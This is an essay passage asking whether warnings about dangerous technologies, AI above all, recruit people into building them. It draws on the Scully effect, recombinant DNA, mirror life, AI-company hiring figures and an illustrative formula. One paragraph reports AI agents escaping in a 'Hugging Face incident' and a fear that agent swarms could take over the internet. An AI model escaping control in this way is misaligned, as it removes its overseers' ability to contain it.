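If *Liar's Poker* did attract students, its vivid characters may have done more than its warnings. There is a survey on whether fictional characters draw people into professions. Dana Scully, a doctor who investigates the paranormal for the FBI in the television series *The X-Files*, supposedly inspired many women to go into science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). For the Geena Davis Institute's *The "Scully Effect"* (2024), researchers questioned 2,021 American women aged 25 or over in February 2018. They compared those who had watched at least eight episodes with those who had watched fewer:

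| | Eight or more episodes | Fewer than eight |
|---|---|---|
| Had considered working in STEM | 40% | 28% |
| Had studied STEM | 28% | 22% |
| Had worked in STEM | 24% | 16% |

Half of the women who knew the character said she had increased their interest in STEM. If the series caused the whole difference in the last row, it led eight of every 100 regular viewers into STEM jobs, which would be an unusually large effect.

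It almost certainly didn't. Women who like science are more likely to watch a series about a scientist, and the researchers don't mention adjusting for this or anything else. About 71% of the women were 40 or older, so they were at least 15 when the series began in 1993, and many must have already chosen a career. The researchers also say that only about 1% of American women work in STEM. That is hard to reconcile with their figure that 16% of the women who rarely watched had worked in STEM, even allowing for those who had since left.

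The survey participants were volunteers, and the researchers counted a difference as significant if chance would produce one that large up to 10% of the time, rather than the more usual 5%. One of the three organisations that ran the survey was 21st Century Fox, whose studio made the series. The results would look much the same whether there was a modest effect or none.

Even if the Scully effect is real, it would be evidence about role models, not danger. Books without warnings can also recruit people. Nielsen writes that Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, credit his textbook on neural networks with helping them get into the field. He later considered taking the book offline.

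### The pause on recombinant DNA

Scientists have also held back after hearing a warning about their own work. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA, and some worried that they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in the journal *Science* asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did.

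The following February about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They decided that most of the work could go ahead with precautions matched to the risk, but that a few experiments were too dangerous to do yet. The US government issued similar rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

The letter almost certainly caused the pause, because nothing else would have made so many competitive scientists stop the same experiments at once. But the pause lasted about seven months, and nobody gave up the field. Herbert Boyer, who had helped invent the technique and signed the letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. His case shows that a person can sincerely warn about a technology and then make a fortune from it, but the warning can't have drawn him into the field because he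 was already working in it.

### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists recommended that nobody be allowed to try to make mirror bacteria, which goes much further than a pause. Many of the molecules of life can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and all known organisms use the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would be an artificial bacterium made entirely of the opposite forms. The scientists' paper, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), argues that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it, so it could spread widely and kill people, animals and plants.

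Some of the 38 had hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves. James Smith, who helped to organise the warning and now directs a fund that works on the problem, told 80,000 Hours that the main attraction was "a really cool technical project". He said that everyone who had wanted to make mirror life was now calling for nobody to make it. If he is right, the technical challenge attracted these scientists, but they gave up the goal when they understood the danger.

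The published warning doesn't fully explain why researchers turned away from mirror life. Kate Adamala, its first author, had been working on a mirror cell but, according to Common Dreams, "changed track" the year before it came out. She and her colleagues seem to have persuaded themselves while privately examining the risks in detail. Earlier public warnings had little effect. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) dates the first to 1992, but the European Union, the United States and China all funded work on mirror life after that, some of it as recently as 2019.

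In the *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria*, which accompanied the article, the scientists admitted that releasing it "inevitably draws attention to a potentially destructive scientific development". They published anyway, for two reasons. Without a warning, well-meaning scientists would probably have made mirror bacteria eventually. And anyone who wanted to use them as a weapon would at present need many skilled people, a large budget and years of work, so a warning would discourage people from helping them long before they could do much with the idea.

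So far this seems to have worked. After a meeting in February 2025, also at Asilomar, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life unless future research shows convincingly that it would be safe. The campaigners who described the meeting for Think Global Health believed all research aimed at making mirror bacteria had stopped. In July 2026, Ireland likewise knew of no active project.

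The warning about mirror life recruited people to work on prevention. Smith was working on AI and biology and planned to move into AI safety, but he quit his other work within two weeks of hearing about mirror life. He guessed that only about ten people worked full-time on the risks, so a newcomer could quickly become useful. The gifted student in the example about Witte's theory, who could see nothing effective to do except join an AI company, would have had an easier choice in this field.

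It is too early to call the warning a lasting success. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to make mirror life was growing, because laboratories had already built several of the parts. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the think tank RAND, estimates that mirror life is still perhaps 10 to 30 years away. Nobody can make a mirror bacterium today, so scientists have given up the hope of making one rather than a working technology. Anyone the warning did attract would also have good reason to keep quiet about it.

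### Why some warnings attract and others restrain

The warnings differed in whether they named a rival and whether the people giving them were respected in the field. The work they warned about also differed in whether it was profitable and whether people could stop without losing much.

| Warning | Rival named? | Did the work pay? | Standing in the field? | Was stopping cheap? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
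| The bomb | Yes, Germany | Modest salaries, but huge research funds | Yes | No, if Germany might succeed | America built it |
| Al-Qaeda | The enemy gave the warning | No | No, but al-Qaeda took its fears seriously | Yes, it had other weapons | A programme began |
| *Liar's Poker* | No | Extremely well | Yes, as a former insider | No, it meant refusing a large salary | Students asked for tips |
| Recombinant DNA | No | Not yet, but soon very well | Yes | A short pause was | A pause, then careful work |
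| Mirror life | No | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Nobody is known to be pursuing it |

We can't tell from five cases which of the four matters most, especially since people remember these cases because something striking happened. All four favoured restraint in the case of mirror life, so we also can't tell whether scientists would have held back if one had been missing. But the pattern makes sense, because a rival gives people a reason to hurry, money gives them a reason to ignore the danger, and scientists find it easier to give up work when they have something equally interesting to do.

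As with the bomb, people have argued for building AI before a rival does. Altman's proposal to Musk named Google, and people who warn about AI today often describe a race between companies or between America and China. Google in 2015 was a much smaller threat than Nazi Germany, so OpenAI's founders had a weaker case for racing than Szilard did, but they reasoned in much the same way.

On pay, AI is closer to the Wall Street described in *Liar's Poker*. Nielsen thinks the long-run effects might well be terrible, but says he is still tempted to work towards superintelligence because "it would be fun and lucrative".

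The early warnings about AI came mostly from Yudkowsky and Bostrom, whom many AI researchers regarded as outsiders. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have as much standing in AI as Berg had in biology, began to warn the public only after the field had become enormous.

People with high standing are more likely to get what they ask for, but they don't always ask for restraint. Einstein's fame helped Szilard get a bomb programme. The heads of AI companies probably have more standing with ambitious young engineers than any campaigner does, and they ask people to build AI carefully.

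Stopping AI would now mean giving up a great deal. Smith contrasts mirror life with AI and nuclear technology, which offer massive benefits along with their risks. Adamala and colleagues could also ask for a narrow ban on mirror organisms and a few of the steps towards them, leaving alone most research on mirror molecules, which may make useful drugs. Dangerous AI is much harder to separate from useful AI, because the same general abilities make a system both useful and dangerous.

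In 2005 almost nobody was trying to build AGI, the work paid badly, and there were no products to give up. Financially, it was much more like mirror life than like Wall Street. If leading AI researchers had examined the danger then as thoroughly as the mirror-life scientists did, they might have agreed not to build AGI. But most of them thought it was too far away to worry about, and those who were worried couldn't stop others by giving up the work themselves.

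## Do warnings bring people to the AI companies today?

Those conditions no longer exist. People learn less from a warning than they did in 2005, but far more people hear it, and those who are qualified can apply to an AI company the same day.

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. He was therefore giving up work on making models more capable. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Fortune (2026) reported that his post had more than 150 million views within two days.

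Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that this estimate was "not unreasonable", according to Ball in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*.

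A few days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that the escape of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident had alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of such agents could take over the whole internet. He wants outside evaluators working inside every frontier company, then limits on the pace of progress that companies in democracies agree among themselves, and finally an attempt to bring in authoritarian governments.

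In their warnings, Coxon and Amodei ask engineers for nearly opposite things. Coxon called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Amodei says that pacing AI development doesn't mean halting it, and that giving up on AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. An engineer who agrees with Amodei can keep building AI and has a reason to prefer doing so at Anthropic.

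Yet even Coxon's warning would make some ambitious 22-year-olds want to work on AI. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes him as saying that superhuman systems will soon "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources".

Anthropic and OpenAI could find out whether any of them did by comparing applications in the weeks before and after 8 September. The comparison would be rough, because news about the companies' products and share sales also attracts applicants, but a sudden jump or fall would be easy to see.

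### Does doom sell?

Critics have mostly asked whether warnings attract customers and investors. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts and spreads inflated claims about a technology's power. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* gives an example from before the AI boom. In the late 2010s many people feared that disinformation on Facebook had decided elections. If advertisements there could do that, they could presumably also sell products, and the journalist Joseph Bernstein pointed out that the alarm "supports Facebook's sales pitch".

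The New Republic made the same charge against Anthropic in May 2026, four months before Coxon resigned. *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* criticizes such companies for regularly warning about AI's dangers and then taking in tens of billions of dollars. The charge became much more common after Coxon's post.

Michael Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning "can be both alarmist and advertising". He jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some work emails. He points out that investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI since March 2023, when Elon Musk and many others signed an open letter asking for a pause. The letter didn't frighten investors away, but the release of ChatGPT four months earlier explains the investment more simply than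 the warning does.

Serazio also studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found that they promised empowerment and efficiency. In some of them, AI organises a book club or writes a child's fan letter. This is awkward for his argument, because companies control what their advertisements say, and these companies chose to promote everyday uses. But they may pitch AI differently to investors and engineers, who want to hear that it is powerful.

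Other commentators think warnings of doom are bad marketing. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, imagines a company selling a microwave oven that cooks food perfectly, paralyses its owners, and might kill them. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, compares AI companies to a Ford that announces its trucks may burst into flames and says it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. He calls this "doom trolling" and wants it to stop. Both comparisons illustrate why warnings would put off customers, but they don't show that warnings put off engineers, some of whom might join the microwave company to fix its product.

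Richard Seymour comes closer to the recruitment question in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He thinks the extinction story is a fantasy because a language model has no goals of its own. In his view, researchers call a regular pattern in its behaviour a goal, then treat that label as something that could cause the model to act. Even if he is right, a false warning could recruit people just as well as a true one.

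Without accusing Coxon or Hubinger of lying, Seymour asks why people who believe AI might kill everyone keep building it. He answers, "The risk is the justification". In his view, they think that if conscientious people don't build AI, worse people will. Seymour dislikes this argument, which Altman made to Musk in 2015. The argument explains why a frightened engineer might stay at an AI company, which has little to do with impressing customers.

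The next day the same magazine ran a reply by Leigh Phillips, *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). Phillips thinks the dangers are real and that the left should fight them with unions and regulation instead of treating whistleblowers as publicists.

Amodei's call to slow down also drew suspicion of self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive made the proposal. But Altman and Musk, who were behind, responded favourably. If the proposal were only a way to protect Anthropic's lead, they would have had good reason to object.

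### Scott Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, lists three motives that cynics attribute to AI companies. They may want to make the product sound impressive, to distract people from the harm AI already does, or to get regulations that shut out smaller competitors. He thinks all three stories are clearly false, for these reasons:

1. AI experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside.
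2. The company leaders who give warnings gave the same ones before they had companies.
3. If these were corporate plots, they would be incredibly stupid ones.

For the first, Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. The survey comes from AI Impacts, so Thomas Dietterich's complaint about leading questions may apply to it too. Alexander also mentions Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton is only partly an outsider, since he worked at Google for about a decade before he began to warn the public.

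The second argument is stronger. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, eight years before Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said in a podcast interview that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety. That year he also hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise OpenAI on policy. Hedley suggested a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept coming back to raising money and asked, "How do we win?" It is very hard to believe that Amodei did all this to raise the share price of a company he hadn't yet thought of.

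Coxon also seems sincere. He told Axios that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that he still owns shares in OpenAI, which might gain value from hype about AI in general. But he accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, so he probably wasn't trying to promote it.

Alexander is probably right about motives, but whether warnings recruit people depends on how listeners respond. A sincere warning can attract people just as well as a cynical one, and may attract them better, because an engineer is more likely to change career for a danger that the speaker plainly believes in. Serazio says that the warnings help to sell AI "intentional or not", and Alexander does not address that claim in his first two arguments.

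Alexander's second argument also supports the view that warnings draw people into AI. Nielsen complained that people heard about the danger and then went into the field. Alexander shows that Amodei, one of the most important people in the industry, was worried about the danger before he joined it. That is good evidence that Amodei means what he says, but it is also what we would expect to see if the worry had helped to bring him in.

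People who argue about criti-hype rarely mention recruits directly. One exception is in *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), which describes what researchers who study AI's present harms and researchers who fear losing control of AI say about each other. Some in the first group complain that talk of extinction helps to "recruit for corporations" that are already doing harm. The paper presents this complaint as part of a quarrel between two stereotypes and gives no figures for it.

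Ball suggests that warnings could also appeal to engineers by flattering them. He thinks the industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are dangerous because hardly anyone else could have made them. A warning that repeats this myth implies that the people who join are brilliant too. However, he names nobody who joined for this reason, and few people would admit to it.

### What people say brought them there

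In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei says that he began as a biologist who hoped to find treatments for serious diseases, and that he joined the AI field in 2014 because he thought AI would eventually be the most effective way to find them. He "quickly came to understand" that AI would also bring serious risks, and then asked himself whether he should work on it at all.

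In this account, the benefits come first and the risks afterwards. Yet he had already argued about those risks with Yudkowsky in 2013. He may have left the meeting out because it didn't convince him, or because a story about curing disease suits the head of a company better. Either way, he would tell a survey that medicine drew him to AI.

When considering whether to work on AI, he decided that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI. Anyone who believes this and trusts their own choices has a reason to join. Anthropic calls its strategy a "race to the top", in which it builds carefully, succeeds commercially, and so pushes its competitors to be careful too. In terms of Witte's theory, this strategy offers a worried engineer a way to control the danger.

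Joe Carlsmith is a clearer case of someone who joined an AI company because he worried about AI. He spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he led a team that studied how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. In Carlsmith (2025), *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he explains that he is moving to Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude. Without his concern about AI, he would probably never have worked for an AI company. But it is debatable whether his move counts as a recruitment effect, because a model with a good character is both safer and easier to sell.

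Staff who move between companies usually give more ordinary reasons. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, spoke to three current and two former DeepMind employees about why their colleagues were leaving. They mentioned large cash offers, low morale, frustration at Google's place in the AI race, and shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Some researchers had also joined DeepMind to do open-ended science and disliked being asked to build products. Nobody in the article mentions the danger of AI as a reason to leave or join.

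Warnings about danger may do more to keep people at AI companies working hard than to attract them there. Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" at Anthropic, which could help justify pushing ahead. Physicists in the Manhattan Project heard similar warnings about Germany.

### Which companies attract people

If danger attracts engineers, Anthropic should find hiring easy, because it talks about danger more than any other AI company, and it does. The first two columns below cover research and advanced-engineering jobs. They come from Nolan's article, which uses figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff through public information. The last column shows how many people hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still at the company two years later, according to the venture capital firm SignalFire.

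| Company | Hires per departure | Yearly growth in these jobs since 2022 | Still there after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 78% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | Not given | 64% |

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to leave Anthropic for OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. SignalFire invests in start-ups and uses its data to help them hire, so it has an interest in showing that talented people leave large companies for young ones. It acknowledged that some of the movement was expected, because Anthropic was "the hot new startup" and DeepMind had many long-serving staff.

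These figures fit the idea that concern about danger helps Anthropic recruit, but they fit other explanations equally well. A small, fast-growing company has many jobs to fill, and few of its staff have been there long enough to get bored. Its shares may also become very valuable. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* notes that Amodei refused to match the enormous salaries Meta offered, which suggests people don't choose Anthropic for salary alone, although the shares could easily make up the difference.

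Meta has talked much less about extinction than Anthropic has. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic and 21% went to Meta. If Anthropic's reputation for taking the danger seriously were a major reason people joined, we might expect a wider gap. DeepMind's retention rate was also only two percentage points below Anthropic's in SignalFire's data.

A researcher who moves from DeepMind to Anthropic was already doing capabilities work, so even if a warning caused the move, it didn't bring a new person into building AI. Anthropic can't have grown so fast only by hiring from its rivals, but neither set of figures shows what first interested the newcomers. Zeki tracks 20,900 people at ten companies. If warnings had brought in 1% of them, or 209 people, these data wouldn't show it.

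People who want to join an AI company may find it hard to get hired. According to SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026), twelve large technology companies, including Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, now hire about 65% fewer new graduates than in 2019. Anthropic and OpenAI aren't among the twelve, and they may hire graduates more freely. But if they also hire few graduates, a warning that doubled the number of students eager to join might hardly change the number hired. Some would do something else instead, such as starting a company. The 2025 graduates of the best American computer science courses were twice as likely as those of 2022 to call themselves founders.

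### Advice to people who are already worried

80,000 Hours has probably given career advice to more people worried about AI than anyone else has. Its recommendation in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024) is "it's complicated".

The charity thinks the vast majority of jobs at frontier companies speed up dangerous AI, including jobs in sales and marketing. Its rule of thumb is to avoid work whose main effect is to bring powerful AI closer, though it allows exceptions. It also thinks some jobs in safety research, policy and information security at these companies are among the most useful in the world, partly because staff there can study the newest models. It says these companies are also among the best places to learn about AI and build a career.

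So a student who takes a warning seriously and follows careful advice about it may well end up at an AI company. Most who follow the advice closely will not do capabilities work, at least at first. But 80,000 Hours warns that people absorb their colleagues' views and that high pay makes it hard to leave. If a safety researcher drifts into capabilities work after three years, the warning still helped bring them there.

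Other advisers are more negative. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tells engineers that no company has a workable way to align smarter-than-human AI and that one more researcher is unlikely to help much. The title is slight evidence that warnings bring people to the companies, because it means that several able engineers who read or know the post's author were thinking about joining a frontier company.

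Whether a worried person should take a safety job at a frontier company depends partly on how easily they could be replaced. Halberstadt (2026) argues in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* that if they turn the job down, someone equally good who doesn't care about extinction will take it, so refusing won't slow OpenAI down at all.

80,000 Hours finds this kind of argument weak. A company that offers you a job probably thinks you are better than the next candidate, and high salaries and fast hiring suggest that it can't get enough good people. If a recruit does 10% more work than the runner-up would have done, a company with only one job to fill gains a tenth of a researcher's work, while a company that would have hired both gains a whole researcher's. Frontier companies seem closer to the second case for their most senior researchers and to the first for everyone else.

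If Halberstadt is right about replacement, warnings hardly speed up or slow down AI development. Engineers who join because of them take jobs that other engineers would have filled, and someone else takes the job when a warning puts an engineer off.

### The safety community's share of progress

Programmes such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, train people to work on the dangers of AI, and some of their graduates go to the AI companies. Whether these graduates count as recruits depends on what one thinks of safety work there. Suppose a programme has 400 graduates, of whom eight go into capabilities work and 100 join safety teams at frontier companies. By the definition of a recruitment effect, the programme has produced at most eight recruits, and fewer if some of the eight would have gone into capabilities work anyway. Someone who agrees with Nielsen that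 safety techniques make better products would worry about all 108.

Safety researchers disagree about how much their community has sped up AI. One side says the effect used to be large and is now much smaller. In this view, when hardly anyone in machine learning took AGI seriously, people worried about safety were a small part of the field but a large part of those trying to build AGI, so they helped create the leading companies. Now that most of the field takes AGI seriously, one more person persuaded by a friend to work on safety speeds up AI very little.

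The other side thinks this underrates what worried people contribute. Many machine-learning researchers talk about AGI now because it has become respectable, but they still don't think hard about what comes next. People who worried early tend to think about it a lot, and they work out a plan that others can follow. On this view, Anthropic caught up with DeepMind and OpenAI partly because its staff took the prospect of AI improving itself seriously, while researchers elsewhere found it embarrassing.

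Both sides agree that people concerned about AI safety helped to start the companies, but they disagree about whether warnings still bring people in today. The second side's example, Anthropic, is plausible but hard to test, because the company also had money, experienced founders and a good deal of luck. If the second side is right, though, counting recruits will miss the most important ones, because a few people with unusual ideas could matter more than hundreds of ordinary engineers.

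Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies to restrain them, and that humanists should take the lead instead. Carlsmith's move to Anthropic is the kind of tie he means, whatever good Carlsmith does there.

### People who leave or never apply

Others have left, as Coxon did. Alexander lists Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 and founded an alignment nonprofit, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander says there are dozens of others. Because these people gave up a great deal, their decisions are better evidence of how fear affects behaviour than survey answers are.

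Fear of AI seems to be common inside the AI companies, and most people who feel it don't resign. In November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable and others said training should stop, but they still worked there. Hubinger also stayed at Anthropic after saying that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade.

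Resignations like Coxon's can change public opinion, but at the 2025 rate they don't shrink Anthropic. The company hired 22 researchers and engineers that year for every one who left. Even if half of those who left had gone because of the danger, which is surely too high an estimate, Anthropic would have hired 44 people for each of them.

People who never apply because of warnings could far outnumber those who have resigned, but they leave no record. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, says that only a few thousand technical experts know how to pursue superintelligent AI. If warnings had kept a few hundred others from joining them, that would matter more than all the resignations so far.

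Halberstadt's complaint about boycotts suggests that some people do refuse to work at AI companies, and that those who take the warnings most seriously are the most likely to turn down even a safety job. Engineers who think the danger is exaggerated, or who enjoy it, have no reason to stay away. Warnings could therefore barely change the number of people building AI but make that group less careful on average.

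## How large would the effect have to be for warnings to do net harm?

Even if warnings bring some reckless engineers into AI and keep some careful ones out, they could still be worth giving, because they also lead people into safety research and persuade voters to support regulation. To compare these effects, we have to measure them in the same unit, and the most convenient is time to prepare. An engineer who brings powerful AI forward by an hour removes an hour in which others could have made it safer, while a safety researcher adds time by doing work that would otherwise have taken longer.

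### A formula with invented numbers

Suppose a warning reaches N people. The hours of preparation it gains are roughly:

hours gained = N × [s × S + v × V + (1 − r) × (d × D − c × C)]

| Term | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| N | People the warning reaches | 100,000 |
| c | Share who enter capabilities work because of it | 20 in 100,000 |
| C | Hours by which the average recruit's work brings powerful AI forward | 1 |
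| d | Share who would have entered capabilities work but now stay out | 40 in 100,000 |
| D | Hours by which the average one of them would have brought it forward | 1 |
| r | Share of all this work that somebody else would do anyway | 80% |
| s | Share who enter safety work because of it | 50 in 100,000 |
| S | Hours of preparation that each of them adds | 1 |
| v | Share who come to support regulation because of it | 5,000 in 100,000 |
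| V | Hours of preparation that each supporter adds | 0.002 |

Two of the values have a little reasoning behind them. If the 20,900 technical staff whom Zeki Data tracks did all the work on frontier AI, and contributed equally, each person's work would bring powerful AI forward by about 25 minutes a year. One person would therefore take about two and a half years to bring it forward by an hour. The 5,000 supporters together delay it by ten hours, which is the average delay they would cause if they raised the chance of a law that delays it six months by about one in 440.

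With these numbers, the 20 recruits subtract only four hours, because other people would have done most of their work anyway. The 40 people whom the warning put off add eight hours, the safety researchers add 50 and the supporters add ten, for a net gain of 64 hours.

Suppose that one of the 20 recruits founds a company that would bring powerful AI forward by 30 days, before we allow for rivals doing the same work. That raises C, the average for all 20 recruits, from 1 hour to about 37. With the other numbers unchanged, the loss from the recruits is now 148 hours, and the warning's net effect is a loss of 80 hours.

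Even a founder who brings AI forward by less than three days, after allowing for rivals, would cancel everything else the warning achieved. But most books don't produce a founder, and if the chance that this one did was below about 45%, the warning would still gain time on average.

The number of people reached changes the size of the result but can't turn a gain into a loss, as long as the shares stay the same. Replacement matters more. If somebody else would do all of the work anyway, it makes no difference who joins or stays away, so only safety work and regulation count. But safety work could count against the warning too. If Nielsen is right that safety techniques speed AI up, and each of the 50 safety researchers causes a net loss of half an hour, the total in the original example becomes a loss of 11 hours.

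### 2014 and 2026

When Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, very few people were trying to build AGI. If there were 200 (another invented number), a year of one person's work brought AGI forward by about 44 hours, compared with 25 minutes today.

Before ChatGPT, other people were also less likely to do the same work. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a forum post about safety researchers who make AI more capable, argues that AI research was then under little market pressure and few people worked at the cutting edge, so even fairly obvious ideas could go undeveloped for a while. It also says that small contributions to AI progress add up if everyone who makes one assumes that someone else would have done it.

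The post also claims that small advances do more harm when they come early, because progress compounds. A commenter asked for equations with numbers, and others pointed out that the claim isn't true of simple exponential growth. If AI's capability doubles every year, a sudden 1% improvement brings every later milestone forward by about five days, whether it happens in 2014 or 2026.

But a founder can also make the whole field grow faster by attracting money and talented people, and then an early start does matter. If capability grows 1% faster from now on, a milestone 12 years away arrives about 43 days sooner, while one a year away arrives less than four days sooner. This is probably the best reason to think OpenAI's founding in 2015 mattered more than a similar company's would now.

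In 2014, so few people were planning to build AGI that a warning could also put off hardly anybody. Suppose a book recruited 20 engineers and put off five, and each engineer would bring AGI forward by 100 hours. If others would have done half of this work anyway, the book brought AGI forward by 750 hours. To make up for that, each of the 50 people it brought into safety work would have to add at least 15 hours.

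Perhaps they did, since almost nobody worked on safety at the time and each new person could make a big difference. But if Legg was right that safety had to wait until people understood how the machines would work, much of the early research could only be of limited use. If one of the 20 recruits was a founder who brought AGI forward by six months after allowing for rivals, each safety researcher would need to add about 100 hours, as much as an engineer took away.

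People learn much less from a warning in 2026 than they did in 2014, since a student choosing a career already knows that AI is important and pays extremely well. A new founder also has to compete with companies that have raised tens of billions of dollars. So each recruit probably speeds up AI development far less than one did in 2014. A warning can also now put off many people, and many more voters might listen to it.

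### Landau-Taylor's critique

Ben Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that people who warn about AI have caused what they wanted to prevent and are about to do it again. He compares them to environmentalists whose opposition to nuclear power led to more coal power stations.

He argues that they convinced software entrepreneurs that superintelligence was achievable and immensely powerful, and that the entrepreneurs then set out to build it. He also recalls asking two leaders of the movement in 2013, including the head of MIRI, why they thought a campaign to raise awareness would help when it might inspire people to speed up the research. Both said this was entirely plausible, but neither argued that the benefits would be larger or seemed to him especially interested in the question.

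This is a critic's memory of a conversation 12 years earlier, but it fits the transcript of MIRI's strategy meeting that October. In that meeting Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI, raised a similar worry about its own research. So the people who took the risk that warnings and safety work would backfire were aware of it.

Landau-Taylor also describes a more direct route into AI companies. He writes that from 2015 effective altruists invited the companies' leaders to speak and recruit at their conferences, and that this became contentious only in 2022, when prominent safety advocates began to criticise the companies in public. He says the movement found, inspired or trained a "substantial fraction" of the companies' top researchers, but gives no figures. Some of those people presumably went to work on safety.

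He forecasts that if campaigners persuade the US government that AI is supremely powerful, it will fund AI for military purposes rather than regulate it to a halt, and will probably employ many of the same researchers. He says it has funded every powerful new technology this way for a century.

In the formula, this would mean that some of the people who come to care about AI policy do harm. Suppose that the warning in the first example, instead of helping to pass a law, raises the chance of a military programme by one in 440, and that the programme would bring powerful AI forward by two years. The warning would then lose 40 hours through politics instead of gaining ten, and its total would fall from 64 hours to 14. A somewhat larger increase in the chance of a programme would bring the total to zero.

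There is some support for the forecast. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), American politicians regularly use the race with China as an argument against regulation. Senator Ted Cruz said that to beat China, the US had to "outrace them in innovation". Gary Marcus goes further in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He thinks talk of doom helped convince the government to try to seize the technology. But a government can want AI for its army simply because it works, and would have noticed that without Yudkowsky's warnings.

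Landau-Taylor admits that the old form of his argument was "too grandiose". He and others had imagined safety researchers racing to build AGI before a foreign project did, but instead American companies competed for profit. He now predicts a government programme again, so his new forecast may also be too grandiose.

### Silence, delay and profit

One reply to Landau-Taylor is that silence would not have reduced the danger. Without warnings, the people they recruited might have done something else, but Google, Microsoft and Baidu would still have noticed in 2012 that neural networks worked. Silence gains zero hours in the formula, which is still better than a warning that loses 80.

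Complete silence about extinction is also no longer possible. If campaigners stopped talking about it, Altman and Amodei could continue, and the public would hear mainly from people who think the answer is to build AI carefully. Their message seems likely to attract more recruits per listener than Yudkowsky's does, although nobody has measured this.

Landau-Taylor argues that extra time is worthless, or worse. He thinks American institutions are in decline, so the government of 2035 will probably handle AI less competently than that of 2025. In early 2025 he saw no good reason to expect AGI soon, but said that if he did, he would want it sooner, before the decline got worse. On this view, every hour of delay does harm, so the signs in the formula should be reversed.

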